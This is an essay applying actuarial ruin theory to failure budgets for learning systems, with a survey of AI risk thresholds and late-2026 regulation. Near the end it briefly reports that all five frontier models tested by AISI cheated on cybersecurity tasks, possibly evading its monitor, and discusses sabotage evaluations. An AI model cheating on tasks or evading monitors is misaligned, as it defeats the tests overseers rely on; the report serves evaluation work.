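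A third approach requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Anyone who can reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost has to do so, even if the system already meets a numerical target. This prevents the target from being treated as permission to take any risk below it. But on its own, ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. A terrible risk would be allowed if reducing it were expensive enough, and a developer racing its competitors might judge very few safety measures practicable.

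The nuclear industry deals with this by adding limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the two British figures in the table. The ALARP duty matters most in the range between them. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal also combined upper limits with a further duty to reduce risk. It tentatively set the spending required under that duty at up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted.

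The same structure suits a failure budget. Benefits can influence the initial choice of the ceiling ε, but a profitable month is not a reason to raise it later. Even below the ceiling, the operator should prevent any failure it can easily prevent. If the robot can avoid most of its ten permitted failures by slowing down near pedestrians, it should slow down.

### Proposals for a numerical AI threshold

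Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which triggers safety measures once a model can do something dangerous. As an illustration, they say a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They propose working backwards from such a limit. Analysts first model how an AI's capabilities could lead to the harm, then find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

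Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to call whatever risk it later estimates acceptable. It also lets regulators compare different kinds of danger and allocate safety resources consistently. The main objection is that AI risk estimates are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

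The objection is weaker for systems with frequent, observable failures. A delivery company can count its robots' near misses and compare its estimate of q with accident records. A developer assessing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon has no such records. The case for a binding number is therefore stronger for delivery robots than for a frontier model (a general-purpose model at the limit of current capabilities), although the frontier model could do far more harm.

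*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public, acting through regulators, first set an acceptable failure rate and that engineers then test whether systems meet it. It notes that no major jurisdiction has set such a rate for high-risk AI. It would leave the choice to public deliberation because engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

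### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring an explicit tolerance, but it lets each company set the level. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI to meet their legal duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Under the Code, providers of the most advanced models must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for weak tests, later capability gains and safeguards that might fail. A provider may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

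The Code also requires providers to report estimates of these risks, but sets no maximum probability. A recital endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data are inadequate, also without giving a number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance. This prevents a company from raising its limit just before a release, but not from setting a high one at the start.

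New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a numerical threshold for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its likelihood. Part of its definition is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's test of likelihood, a "foreseeable and material risk". Lawyers could argue that a 1% chance of such an event is material, or that 0.01% is. An operator could still use the severity threshold to define the event for a failure budget, if it also counted smaller harms that add up across incidents.

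The federal government relies mainly on voluntary steps and self-policing, according to Izaguirre's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and New York's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a limit on the probability of mass death does not become outdated when a new model appears.

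Developers' frameworks mostly describe tolerable risk in words. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon as a typical threshold, and argues that the phrase identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That framework refers to capabilities that "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm or present a "meaningful risk" of new ones. A label such as "low" in a risk report has the same defect, because two readers can agree on the label while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

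| Rule or proposal | Harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues' illustration | Malicious actor acquires a biological weapon | Increase of 0.01% |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers that the provider defines | "Acceptable", by the provider's own criteria |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
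| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | "Significantly increase", "meaningful risk" |

A developer could instead limit a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. This would fairly measure one company's contribution, but it would work badly as a limit for society. If each release adds a small risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. A limit on marginal risk therefore also needs a limit on total risk, for the same reason that 1,000 robots cannot each have the full failure budget.

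AI companies have not stated a tolerable probability of ruin in public testimony. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state the level of catastrophic risk at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, and would not promise to automatically block the release of a model that had failed independent safety tests. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the same hearing that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. This puts the probability above 50%, but it is one person's estimate of the risk and does not specify how much risk would be tolerable.

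An operator who wants a failure budget therefore has to supply the number. The delivery company could state before training begins that it accepts at most a 1% chance of the robot permanently injuring anyone during its first million steps, and that any later steps count against the same 1%. The people who share the pavement with the robot, or a regulator acting for them, could then reject the figure before the robot puts anyone at risk.

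## Calculating the budget with a surplus process

The delivery company can divide its 1% tolerance between two kinds of failure. The robot could permanently injure someone, or it could do so much ordinary damage that the company runs out of money for repairs and cannot compensate the owners of crushed parcels and scraped walls. If the company allots 0.5% to each, the chance that at least one happens is at most 1%. The split need not be equal, and a company that regards an injury as far worse than an unpaid bill should allot less to injuries.

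Actuaries worked out the financial half of this problem long ago, because an insurer, like the company's repair fund, starts with a reserve, collects a steady income and pays for losses that arrive at unpredictable times.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg laid the foundations of the surplus process in his 1903 doctoral thesis. Englund and Martin-Löf write in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar* that the thesis described an insurer's total claims by what mathematicians now call a compound Poisson process, which nobody had defined before. Lundberg studied the probability of ruin in 1926, but his notation was so individual that many scholars gave up trying to read the work. Harald Cramér deciphered it and published clear accounts of it in 1930 and 1955, so the model is now called the Cramér–Lundberg model.

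In this model, the surplus at time t is

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Here u is the initial budget, c is the income per month and S(t) is the sum of all losses up to time t. Losses arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and the time since the last loss does not affect when the next one comes. Loss sizes are independent and follow the same distribution, with mean μ. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability that this ever happens.

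Losses average λμ per month in the long run. If income is less than this, the surplus drifts downwards and ruin is certain. Ruin is also certain if income equals average losses, because the surplus has no tendency to rise and its random swings eventually exceed any reserve. *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition* (Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys, 2023) gives a simplified proof for the equal case. A fund meant to last forever therefore needs c > λμ, which actuaries call the net profit condition.

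### Lundberg's inequality

The net profit condition makes survival possible, but the company also needs to know how likely survival is. Lundberg's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of ruin. Pham's *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* (2008) credits the actuary Hans Gerber with a short derivation. The derivation converts the surplus, U(t), into a danger score, e^(−RU(t)), where R is a positive number still to be chosen. The score is close to 0 when the fund is large, 1 when it is empty and above 1 when it is in deficit.

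1. Work out how the average score changes. Over t months, income multiplies the score by e^(−cRt). Losses multiply it, on average, by e^(λ(m(R) − 1)t), where m(R) is the average of e^(RX) for a single loss of size X.
2. Choose R so that the two effects cancel, which requires λ(m(R) − 1) = cR. The expected future score then always equals the present score, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.
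3. Stop the clock at ruin or at some fixed time T, whichever comes first. A martingale keeps its average under such a rule, so the average score at that moment is still the starting score, e^(−Ru).
4. Ignore the runs that survived. No score is negative, so leaving them out cannot raise the total. Every ruined run has a score above 1, so the probability of ruin by time T is at most e^(−Ru).
5. Let T grow. The limit in step 4 does not depend on T, so it holds for all time: ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

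Both sides of the equation in step 2 are zero when R is zero. As R increases, cR rises faster at first because c is greater than λμ, but λ(m(R) − 1) curves upwards and eventually overtakes it. The adjustment coefficient is the positive value of R at which the two sides cross. This value exists only if very large losses are rare enough for m(R) to be finite. If they are not, the losses are heavy-tailed and the budget needs a different calculation.

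### A budget of 25.4 average losses

Suppose the robot has become fairly competent and causes one loss a month. One unit of money equals the average loss, and loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small losses are common and about 5% are more than three times the average. The company pays 1.25 units into the repair fund every month.

For these losses, m(R) = 1/(1 − R), so the equation in step 2 becomes R/(1 − R) = 1.25R, which gives R = 0.2. *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives the general solution for exponential losses as R = (c − λμ)/(cμ). By Lundberg's inequality, the chance of ruin is at most e^(−0.2u), so it is at most 0.5% when u is about 26.5.

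This is slightly more than the company needs, because step 4 treats every ruined run as if it had a score of only 1. In fact the last loss overshoots, leaving the fund in deficit by an average of 1, and the average score at ruin is 1.25. In the runs that survive forever, the fund keeps growing and the score goes to zero. The starting score must therefore equal 1.25 times the probability of ruin, which gives the exact result:

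ψ(u) = 0.8e^(−0.2u)

At a tolerance of 0.5%, u is about 25.4. If the average loss costs $400, the company has to start with a little over $10,000.

The result depends heavily on how far income exceeds average losses:

| Monthly income | R | Budget for a 0.5% chance of ruin | Chance of ruin with a budget of 25.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | no budget is enough | 100% |
| 1.05 | 0.048 | 110 | 28% |
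| 1.10 | 0.091 | 57 | 9% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 25.4 | 0.5% |
| 1.50 | 0.33 | 14.7 | 0.014% |

If the company expects an income of 1.25 a month but receives 1.10, its income is 12% lower than expected and its chance of ruin is 18 times higher. An error in the estimated loss rate has a similar effect. *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* (2026) extends Lundberg's bound to reserves set from data, where a misleading sample can also cause ruin.

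A stricter tolerance, by contrast, requires little extra surplus. Reducing the chance of ruin from 0.5% to 0.05% takes a starting surplus larger by 11.5 average losses, and each further tenfold reduction takes the same increase again. Insurers can afford to be very safe because the bound on the chance of ruin falls exponentially as the starting surplus grows.

Robots can also share a fund. A fleet of 1,000 has λ = 1,000 and c = 1,250, so both sides of the equation in step 2 grow by the same factor and R is still 0.2. A fund of 25.4 average losses protects the whole fleet as well as it protected one robot. The fund's balance rises and falls in the same way, only 1,000 times faster. This works only if the losses are independent.

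### How long the fund has to last

The fund of 25.4 covers an unlimited future, which may be more than the company needs. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011) show in *Notes on Risk Theory* that ruin, if it comes, tends to come at a predictable time. In the example, this is about 3.2u months after the start, or 81 months for a fund of 25.4. The unlimited formula is a reasonable approximation for planning periods longer than this, but it greatly overstates the risk for much shorter ones. Their bound on early ruin puts the chance of ruin in the first year at no more than 0.024%, and a fund of 18.2 would keep the one-year risk below 0.5%.

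In the same analysis, losses in the runs that end in ruin typically come 25% more often than normal and are 25% larger. They total about 1.56 a month against an income of 1.25, so the fund shrinks by 0.31 a month and is empty after 81 months. When losses are light-tailed, a large fund therefore usually fails through a long period of above-normal losses rather than a single disaster. An operator who watches the balance has years to notice the decline.

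A fund can also work without income if the trial has an end date, but it will certainly run out if the trial never ends. The losses of a single year exceed 27.3 with a probability of 0.5%, so a company that pays nothing into the fund needs about 27.3 at the start to get through one year. That is more than it needs to last forever with an income of 1.25 a month.

### What counts as a loss

To use the model for a learning system, an operator has to decide what each term stands for:

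| Term | For an insurer | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| u | Initial reserve | Repair fund at the start |
| λ | Claims per month | Costly failures per month |
| X | Size of one claim | Cost of making good one failure |
| c | Premiums per month | Money paid into the fund per month |
| ψ(u) | Chance of insolvency | Chance that the fund cannot cover the damage |

The size of a loss depends on what the operator compares it with. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, charges each action of an AI agent according to how much worse it is than a safe default that the contract fixes beforehand. If the default for the robot is to stop and call a human, the loss from driving on is the expected damage beyond what stopping would have caused. This excludes delays that would have happened anyway. But Chen acknowledges that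 the charge is not unique, since it depends on the chosen default and on what the system does afterwards. An operator who picks a harmful default can give almost any action a small charge, so the people who bear the losses should have a say in choosing the default.

A learner can also take the surplus into account when it acts. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget, updated after every step, in the state that the learner observes. The learner can then take a narrow path when the budget is full and avoid it when the budget is low. An insurer in the classical model cannot adjust this way, because it receives the same kinds of claims however little money it has left. The model therefore tends to overstate the risk from a learner that becomes more careful as its budget shrinks.

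### What counts as income

Income is the harder term to translate, because an operator could easily invent it. A payment should count as income to the fund only if the person who bore the loss would accept it as compensation for that loss.

Delivery fees pass this test once the company has set the cash aside, because it can use them to replace a parcel or repaint a wall. Payouts from an insurer or from the maker of a faulty wheel also pass. If the company repairs its own robot cheaply, it can either record a smaller loss or record the full loss and add the recovered value as income. Doing both would count the repair twice.

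Earned benefit usually fails the test, because benefit to one party does not restore another's loss, even if the total benefit is far larger. Suppose the robots save the town's residents 1,000 hours a month. That may be an excellent reason to run the service, but a pedestrian with a broken leg cannot use the hours that other people saved. A month without accidents should not add to the budget either, because it has not repaired anything. It is evidence that λ is low, and the company may revise its estimate accordingly.

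The company therefore needs a separate account for each group that bears a different kind of loss. Some of these accounts will have no legitimate income, so they fail the net profit condition. For those accounts, the only safe arrangement is a fixed budget with an end date.

Discounting can also add income to the budget without anyone deciding to allow it. Many learning algorithms discount the future by multiplying the weight of a failure by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. To track the budget, *Beyond Hard Constraints* divides what remains by this factor after each step. With a factor of 0.99, an unspent budget doubles in about 70 steps. This growth makes sense for money that earns interest but not for injuries, because a person whom the robot hits on step 70 is hurt just as badly as one whom it hits on step 1.

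Even legitimate income can make the fund too large. The fund in the example grows by 0.25 a month on average, so after ten years it will hold about 55 average losses, more than double the initial budget. Englund and Martin-Löf point out that Lundberg had already noticed that income would have to vary to prevent such growth. A company might want to withdraw the excess, and a regulator might not want a good record to allow more damage. But if the company withdraws everything above a fixed cap, ruin becomes certain in the long run, because every year there is some minimum chance of a run of losses that would empty even a full fund. A company that caps its fund should therefore calculate the risk of ruin over a finite period.

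### Deficits that someone repairs in time

In the classical model, ruin occurs as soon as the surplus falls below zero. This is too strict for harm that can be repaired before a deadline. If the robot breaks a shop window when the fund is nearly empty, and the company pays out of next month's income, the shopkeeper has to wait but suffers no lasting loss.

Dassios and Wu (2008), in *Parisian ruin with exponential claims*, proposed a more lenient definition of ruin, in which the surplus has to stay below zero continuously for a specified time. This is called "Parisian" ruin after Parisian options, financial contracts whose payoff depends on how long a price stays beyond a barrier.

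For exponential losses and a fixed grace period of r months, the result of Lkabous, Czarna and Renaud (2016), in *Parisian ruin for a refracted Lévy process*, reduces to

ψ_r(u) = e^(−Ru) × (1 − (c − λμ)r/A)

where A is the average gain in surplus over r months, counting any period with a net loss as zero. In the example, a three-month grace period gives A = 1.43 and reduces the factor in front of the exponential from 0.8 to 0.48. The company then needs an initial fund of 22.8 instead of 25.4.

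The saving is small because the grace period leaves R unchanged. Aurzada and Buck (2019), in *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital*, prove this for a wide class of such models. When losses are light-tailed and the initial fund is large, tolerating temporary deficits only multiplies the probability of ruin by a constant. In one of their examples, whenever the fund falls into deficit, an investor appears with probability p and pays until the fund is back at zero. With p = 0.5, the probability of ruin falls by only a sixth, because the rescued company starts again with an empty fund and has an 80% chance of another deficit. Even with p = 0.9, the probability of ruin falls by only 64%. Adding five times the average loss to the initial fund achieves about the same reduction and is more dependable, because it doesn't rely on anyone's help.

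The rules for the grace period also matter. If the grace period restarts with every deficit, a company that pays each victim eleven weeks late never breaks a three-month deadline. *On the distribution of cumulative Parisian ruin* (2015) analyses a stricter version that counts the total time spent in deficit. Nguyen and Borovkov (2021), in *Parisian ruin with random deficit-dependent delays for spectrally negative Lévy processes*, let the grace period depend on the size of the deficit and be zero for some deficits.

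A variable deadline suits AI failures best, because the time available to undo them ranges from weeks for a backed-up file to none for a leaked document. The deadline should reflect when the harm becomes permanent for the person who bears it. For example, a small shop that cannot trade without its window may go out of business long before the company's three months are over.

### Why terminal harm needs a second budget

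These calculations assume that money can compensate for every loss. Suppose instead that a share q of failures is terminal, ending the process regardless of the surplus. If the robot keeps running for t months, the chance that it avoids terminal harm is e^(−λqt), which does not depend on the initial budget u. With one failure a month and q = 1/1,000, the chance of terminal harm is 1.2% after one year and 11% after ten, whether the fund can cover 25 average losses or 25 million. A larger fund can even increase the danger, because it allows the robot to keep failing for longer.

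What the company can limit is the number of failures, N. As in the earlier estimate of ten failures, N has to satisfy

(1 − q)^N ≥ 1 − ε

With q = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.5%, five failures give a survival probability of 99.501%, just above the required 99.5%. A sixth would reduce it to 99.40%, so the failure budget is five. The full 1% tolerance allowed ten failures, but the company has reserved half of that tolerance for the risk of running out of money.

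The budget holds whether or not failures turn terminal independently, because five risks of at most 1/1,000 add up to at most 0.5%. *RECREG* (2026) adds up risks in the same way for a learner whose risk varies from step to step. If the risks allowed at each step add up to at most ε, the learner stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

That theorem also requires a fallback policy that meets the safety limit from the starting state. A failure budget has the same requirement. Stopping after the fifth failure protects people only if the robot can stop without causing a sixth, and a robot that switches off in the middle of a road could still cause one. If stopping carries a risk, the company has to subtract that risk from ε before calculating N.

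Constrained learning algorithms can handle a limit on terminal harm directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes constraints on the probability that an agent ever enters a catastrophic or irrecoverable state, with examples from spacecraft docking, intensive care and bankruptcy. If the only cost is a cost of 1 on entering such a state, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, so the designer can limit it to ε.

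A single budget lets a policy trade terminal harm against smaller losses, even if terminal harm has a high weight. Suppose the company counts a permanent injury as 1,000 average losses. A policy that saves ten average losses in broken parcels could then accept an extra 1% chance of injuring someone and still break even. That extra chance alone is twice the tolerance for terminal harm, but the total loss would not show it. Raising the weight makes such trades rarer, but only a separate limit rules them out.

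The company therefore needs two budgets, one in losses and one in failures. They respond very differently to the same changes:

| | Budget in losses | Budget in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.5% | 25.4 average losses | 5 failures |
| Tolerance of 0.05% | 36.9 average losses | No failures |
| Extra income | Reduces the budget needed | Has no effect |
| Fleet of 1,000 independent robots | 25.4 for the whole fleet | 5 for the whole fleet |
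| Temporary deficit | Acceptable if repaired in time | Never acceptable |

The robot has to stop when either budget runs out. In the example, the failure budget is the tighter one. At one failure a month per robot, a single robot will use up its five failures in about five months, and a fleet of 1,000 in less than four hours. The repair fund can be smaller, since it only has to pay for five failures. Their total cost has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 12.6 average losses, so a fund of that size would be enough even without income.

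If only one failure in a million is terminal, the failure budget rises to 5,012, which would last a single robot more than 400 years, and the repair fund becomes the limit that matters. A rate this low might be realistic for a warehouse robot that works behind a fence, but probably not for one that drives among pedestrians.

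## Correcting for large losses, shared causes and unknown rates

The repair fund of 25.4 average losses depends on three assumptions: very large losses are extremely rare, losses arrive independently, and the company knows how often they arrive. A learning system could violate any of them. The budget of five failures assumes less, but it needs a value for the terminal share q, which is harder to measure than anything else in the calculation.

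### Losses with a heavy tail

Under the exponential distribution, only about one loss in 22,000 exceeds ten times the average. Suppose instead that a loss exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−2). The average is still 1, the robot still causes one loss a month, and the company still pays in 1.25. Most losses are smaller than before, with half below 0.41 instead of 0.69. But one in 121 now exceeds ten times the average, and about one in 10,000 exceeds a hundred times. AI agents may well have losses of this kind, since a command that deletes one file can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a whole disk.

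With losses this heavy-tailed there is no adjustment coefficient, so Lundberg's inequality gives no budget. Actuaries can still calculate the risk for a large group of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2015) defines a distribution as subexponential if the chance that several independent losses add up to more than x, divided by the chance that the largest of them exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows.

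An extreme total therefore almost always comes from a single loss, a pattern that mathematicians call the principle of one big jump. If two of the robot's heavy-tailed losses add up to more than 100, the chance that one of them exceeds 100 on its own is 98%, compared with 2% for two exponential losses.

The principle leads to a simple estimate of ruin. After t months, the fund typically stands near u + (c − λμ)t, and only a loss larger than that can empty it. Such losses arrive at a rate of λ times the probability that a single loss is so large. Adding this up over all future months gives the formula that Aurzada and Buck state for large u:

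ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ P(X > x) dx, where the integral runs from u to infinity

In the example, the integral is 1/(1 + u) and the factor in front of it is 1/0.25 = 4, so ψ(u) ≈ 4/(1 + u). A tolerance of 0.5% then requires a fund of about 800, or $320,000 instead of $10,000 if the average loss is $400. This estimate is slightly too low. *Ruin probabilities and overshoots for general Lévy insurance risk processes* (Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller, 2004) gives an exact series for the probability of ruin, which puts the requirement at about 845. The old fund of 25.4 would leave a 20% chance of ruin.

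Making ruin ten times less likely also now takes a fund ten times as large, about 8,000 average losses, instead of an extra 11.5 average losses.

With heavy-tailed losses, ruin also comes without the years of warning that precede it when losses are light-tailed. When a fund of 800 fails, the deficit exceeds 800 about half the time, whereas with exponential losses the average deficit is 1. A three-month grace period brings in only 3.75. Aurzada and Buck prove that, for large funds with heavy-tailed losses, allowing temporary deficits barely changes the probability of ruin, as long as a fund cannot recover from very deep deficits.

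An end date helps much more. By the same approximation, a fund of about 140 is enough for ten years. A limit on the size of a single loss helps even more. If the company restricts the robot's speed and the value of its parcels so that no failure can cost more than 20 times the average loss, an adjustment coefficient exists again, at about 0.094, and a fund of 56 is enough even with no end date. Insurers have formulas for the capital needed to cover heavy-tailed losses, but limiting the damage will often cost less than holding that capital.

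The company cannot safely infer from a short record that its losses are light-tailed. Even with the heavy tail, there is a 44% chance that a hundred losses, which take one robot more than eight years to produce, include none above ten times the average. Unless a physical or contractual limit caps the damage, the company should plan for the heavy tail.

### Copies that fail together

The fleet of 1,000 robots could share a fund of 25.4 only because the robots' losses were independent. Suppose instead that 1% of the losses come from faults in the shared software, and that each fault makes all 1,000 robots cause a loss at once. The fleet still averages 1,000 losses a month, but a shared fault, which actuaries call a common shock, occurs about once in eight years.

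With a fund of 25.4 average losses, the chance of ruin rises from 0.5% to about 4%, because the fund needs nearly four months without a shared fault before it can absorb one. To get back to 0.5%, the company has to start with a fund of about 890 average losses, 35 times as large.

Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, study clustering in general. They run an ordinary surplus process on a random clock that is right on average but occasionally jumps ahead, so all the losses from the skipped period arrive together. Clustering does not change average losses or the income needed to cover them, but it reduces the adjustment coefficient whenever that coefficient still exists.

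It may also cease to exist. One of their examples starts with the robot's exponential losses. Only a tenth of the clock's time passes in jumps, but the jump lengths are heavy-tailed, so the probability of ruin falls as a power of u, and that power can be arbitrarily small. If the probability falls as u^(−0.1) and income is 1.25, their formula gives a fund of more than 10^16 average losses for a 0.5% tolerance. This case is extreme, but every individual loss is light-tailed, so an operator who studied losses one at a time would see no danger.

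Shared causes can also act slowly. In a regime-switching model, the income and the rate and size of losses all depend on a state of the world that changes at random. Palmowski (2021), in *Ruin probabilities for risk process in a regime switching environment*, gives road conditions as an example from car insurance. The net profit condition only has to hold on average over the states in such a model, so the fund can shrink for as long as a bad state lasts.

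Suppose a robot causes 0.8 losses a month in normal conditions and 2.8 in bad ones. Bad conditions last ten months on average and make up a tenth of the time, so the long-run average is still one loss a month. The adjustment coefficient falls from 0.2 to about 0.034, so by Lundberg's argument the company needs a fund of about 155 instead of 26.5. A learner may enter a period of bad conditions whenever its surroundings change faster than it can relearn them.

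Adding more robots doesn't average out losses from a shared cause. If the monthly losses of any two robots have a correlation of 0.05, the average loss across 1,000 robots, or even a million, varies about as much as it would across 20 independent ones.

There is little direct evidence on how often copies of an AI model fail together, but different models do share faults. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. A shared tendency to cheat does not mean the models fail together, since they may cheat on different tasks at different times. But copies of one model have identical weights, so they probably share more faults than these five models do.

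The limit of five failures still holds when failures share a cause, but it can become impossible to enforce. A fault that strikes the whole fleet at once causes 1,000 failures before anyone can stop the robots. If each failure turns terminal independently of the others, the chance of terminal harm is again 63%. The company could release each update to no more than five robots until it has some evidence that the update works. Smaller releases also protect the repair fund. If a fault could affect only 100 robots at a time, a fund of 100 would be enough, even if such faults came ten times as often.

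### Income that may not cover the losses

The calculations for all these funds hold only if income exceeds average losses, and the company may not know whether it does. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot causes 1.3 losses a month. Average losses would then exceed the income of 1.25, and ruin would be certain in the long run. The overall probability of ruin is 10% plus 90% of the earlier probability, so it never falls below 10%, however large the fund is.

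Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, derive a general version of this result. They treat the unknown parameter as a single random draw, calculate the probability of ruin for each possible value, and average over those values, a method called mixing. As the initial capital u grows, the result approaches the probability that the parameter violates the net profit condition. Better information or a higher income can reduce that probability, but more initial capital cannot.

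A 10% doubt is not unusual. If one robot has caused 24 losses in 24 months, a standard Bayesian calculation with an uninformative prior gives an 11% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.25 a month. To bring this down to 0.5%, the company would need a record of about 121 losses in 121 months. A fleet of 1,000 robots would produce that many losses in four days, but the company could learn very little from those four days about the loss rate next winter or after the next software update.

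Mixing also connects unknown rates with heavy tails. Suppose every loss is exponential with average 1/θ, and nobody knows θ. If θ follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, a single loss exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−2), exactly as in the heavy-tailed example. If each loss has its own θ, the losses are independent and a fund of about 800 is enough. If the same θ applies to all of them, the formula of Albrecher and colleagues becomes

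ψ(u) = 0.191 + 0.359/(1 + u)

and no fund is enough:

| Initial fund | Exponential losses, known average | Heavy-tailed losses, independent | Exponential losses, one unknown average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4 | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 in a billion | 5% | 19.5% |
| 800 | practically zero | 0.5% | 19.2% |
| 8,000 | practically zero | 0.05% | 19.1% |

If the company collected one loss from each of many unrelated systems, the data would look the same in the last two columns. The company needs repeated losses from the same system to tell the two cases apart.

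Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence*, find this pattern of a constant plus a term that shrinks like 1/u in a wide class of models with mixing. The constant need not mean disaster, because it is calculated for a company that carries on regardless of its losses. Dutang and colleagues also let "ruin" mean that a firm gives up an activity once it realises that the activity is unprofitable. For the delivery company this outcome is much better than insolvency, because the company can still pay the people whose property the robot has damaged. It could also raise its income as losses reveal the true rate. Albrecher and colleagues trace the use of mixing for such adjustable premiums to work by Bühlmann in 1972. Giving up the activity and raising income both require the company to monitor its losses while the fund still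 has money.

### Estimating the terminal share

An operator can learn the rate of ordinary losses by waiting, but estimating q this way requires people to suffer the harm that the budget is supposed to prevent. Suppose a robot has failed n times without any terminal harm. If q were 1/1,000 or more, the chance of seeing no terminal harm in n failures would be at most 0.999^n, which drops to 5% after about 3,000 failures. The operator therefore needs about 3,000 failures with no terminal harm to be 95% confident that q is at most 1/1,000.

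This is 600 times the budget of five. The ratio is roughly 3/ε, so it is about the same for every small q. If the terminal share were one in a million, the budget would be about 5,000 failures, and justifying it would take three million. An operator can never confirm q at this level of confidence from failures within the budget.

The experiment would also be unethical. If q is 1/1,000, a company that sets out to collect 3,000 failures has a 95% chance of causing at least one terminal harm. If a robot uses up its budget of five failures without terminal harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below 45%.

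If the company is unsure about q, it should base the budget on the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that q is 1/1,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1/50. The average is 0.29%, nearly three times the likelier value. One failure keeps the risk below 0.5%, but two raise it to 0.58%, so the budget falls from five failures to one. A single best estimate of q can be misleading because most of this average comes from the unlikely, pessimistic value.

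Tests of AI models often produce clean records too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage in tests of four models. Such a result is reassuring, but we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of sabotage is below about three divided by the number of independent tests. Three hundred clean tests, for example, are compatible with a rate of 1%. If many of the tests are variations on one scenario, fewer of them are independent, and the upper limit on the rate is higher.

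### Substitutes for terminal outcomes

Near misses can help because they split a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose one failure in 20 brings the robot into contact with a person, and one such contact in 50 causes permanent injury. Then q = 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000. The company can estimate the first fraction from a modest number of failures, perhaps in a closed yard with dummies, and the second from accident records for vehicles of similar weight and speed.

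The multiplication is valid only if the second fraction applies to the contacts that the robot causes. If the robot mostly hits people in fog, when they can't see it in time to step aside, a larger share of contacts will cause injury than in ordinary accident records. Errors in the two fractions also multiply, so if both are really twice as large as estimated, q is four times as large.

A simulator can produce thousands of failures without hurting anyone, but its estimate of the terminal share is only as good as its model of how people get hurt. For language models, developers can replay real conversations instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and having a new model continue them. It warns that results from traditional tests may correlate poorly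 with behaviour in deployment, partly because the test cases are unrepresentative. This method improves the estimate of how often a model will fail. It is less useful for estimating q, because what a user does with a bad answer happens after the conversation has ended.

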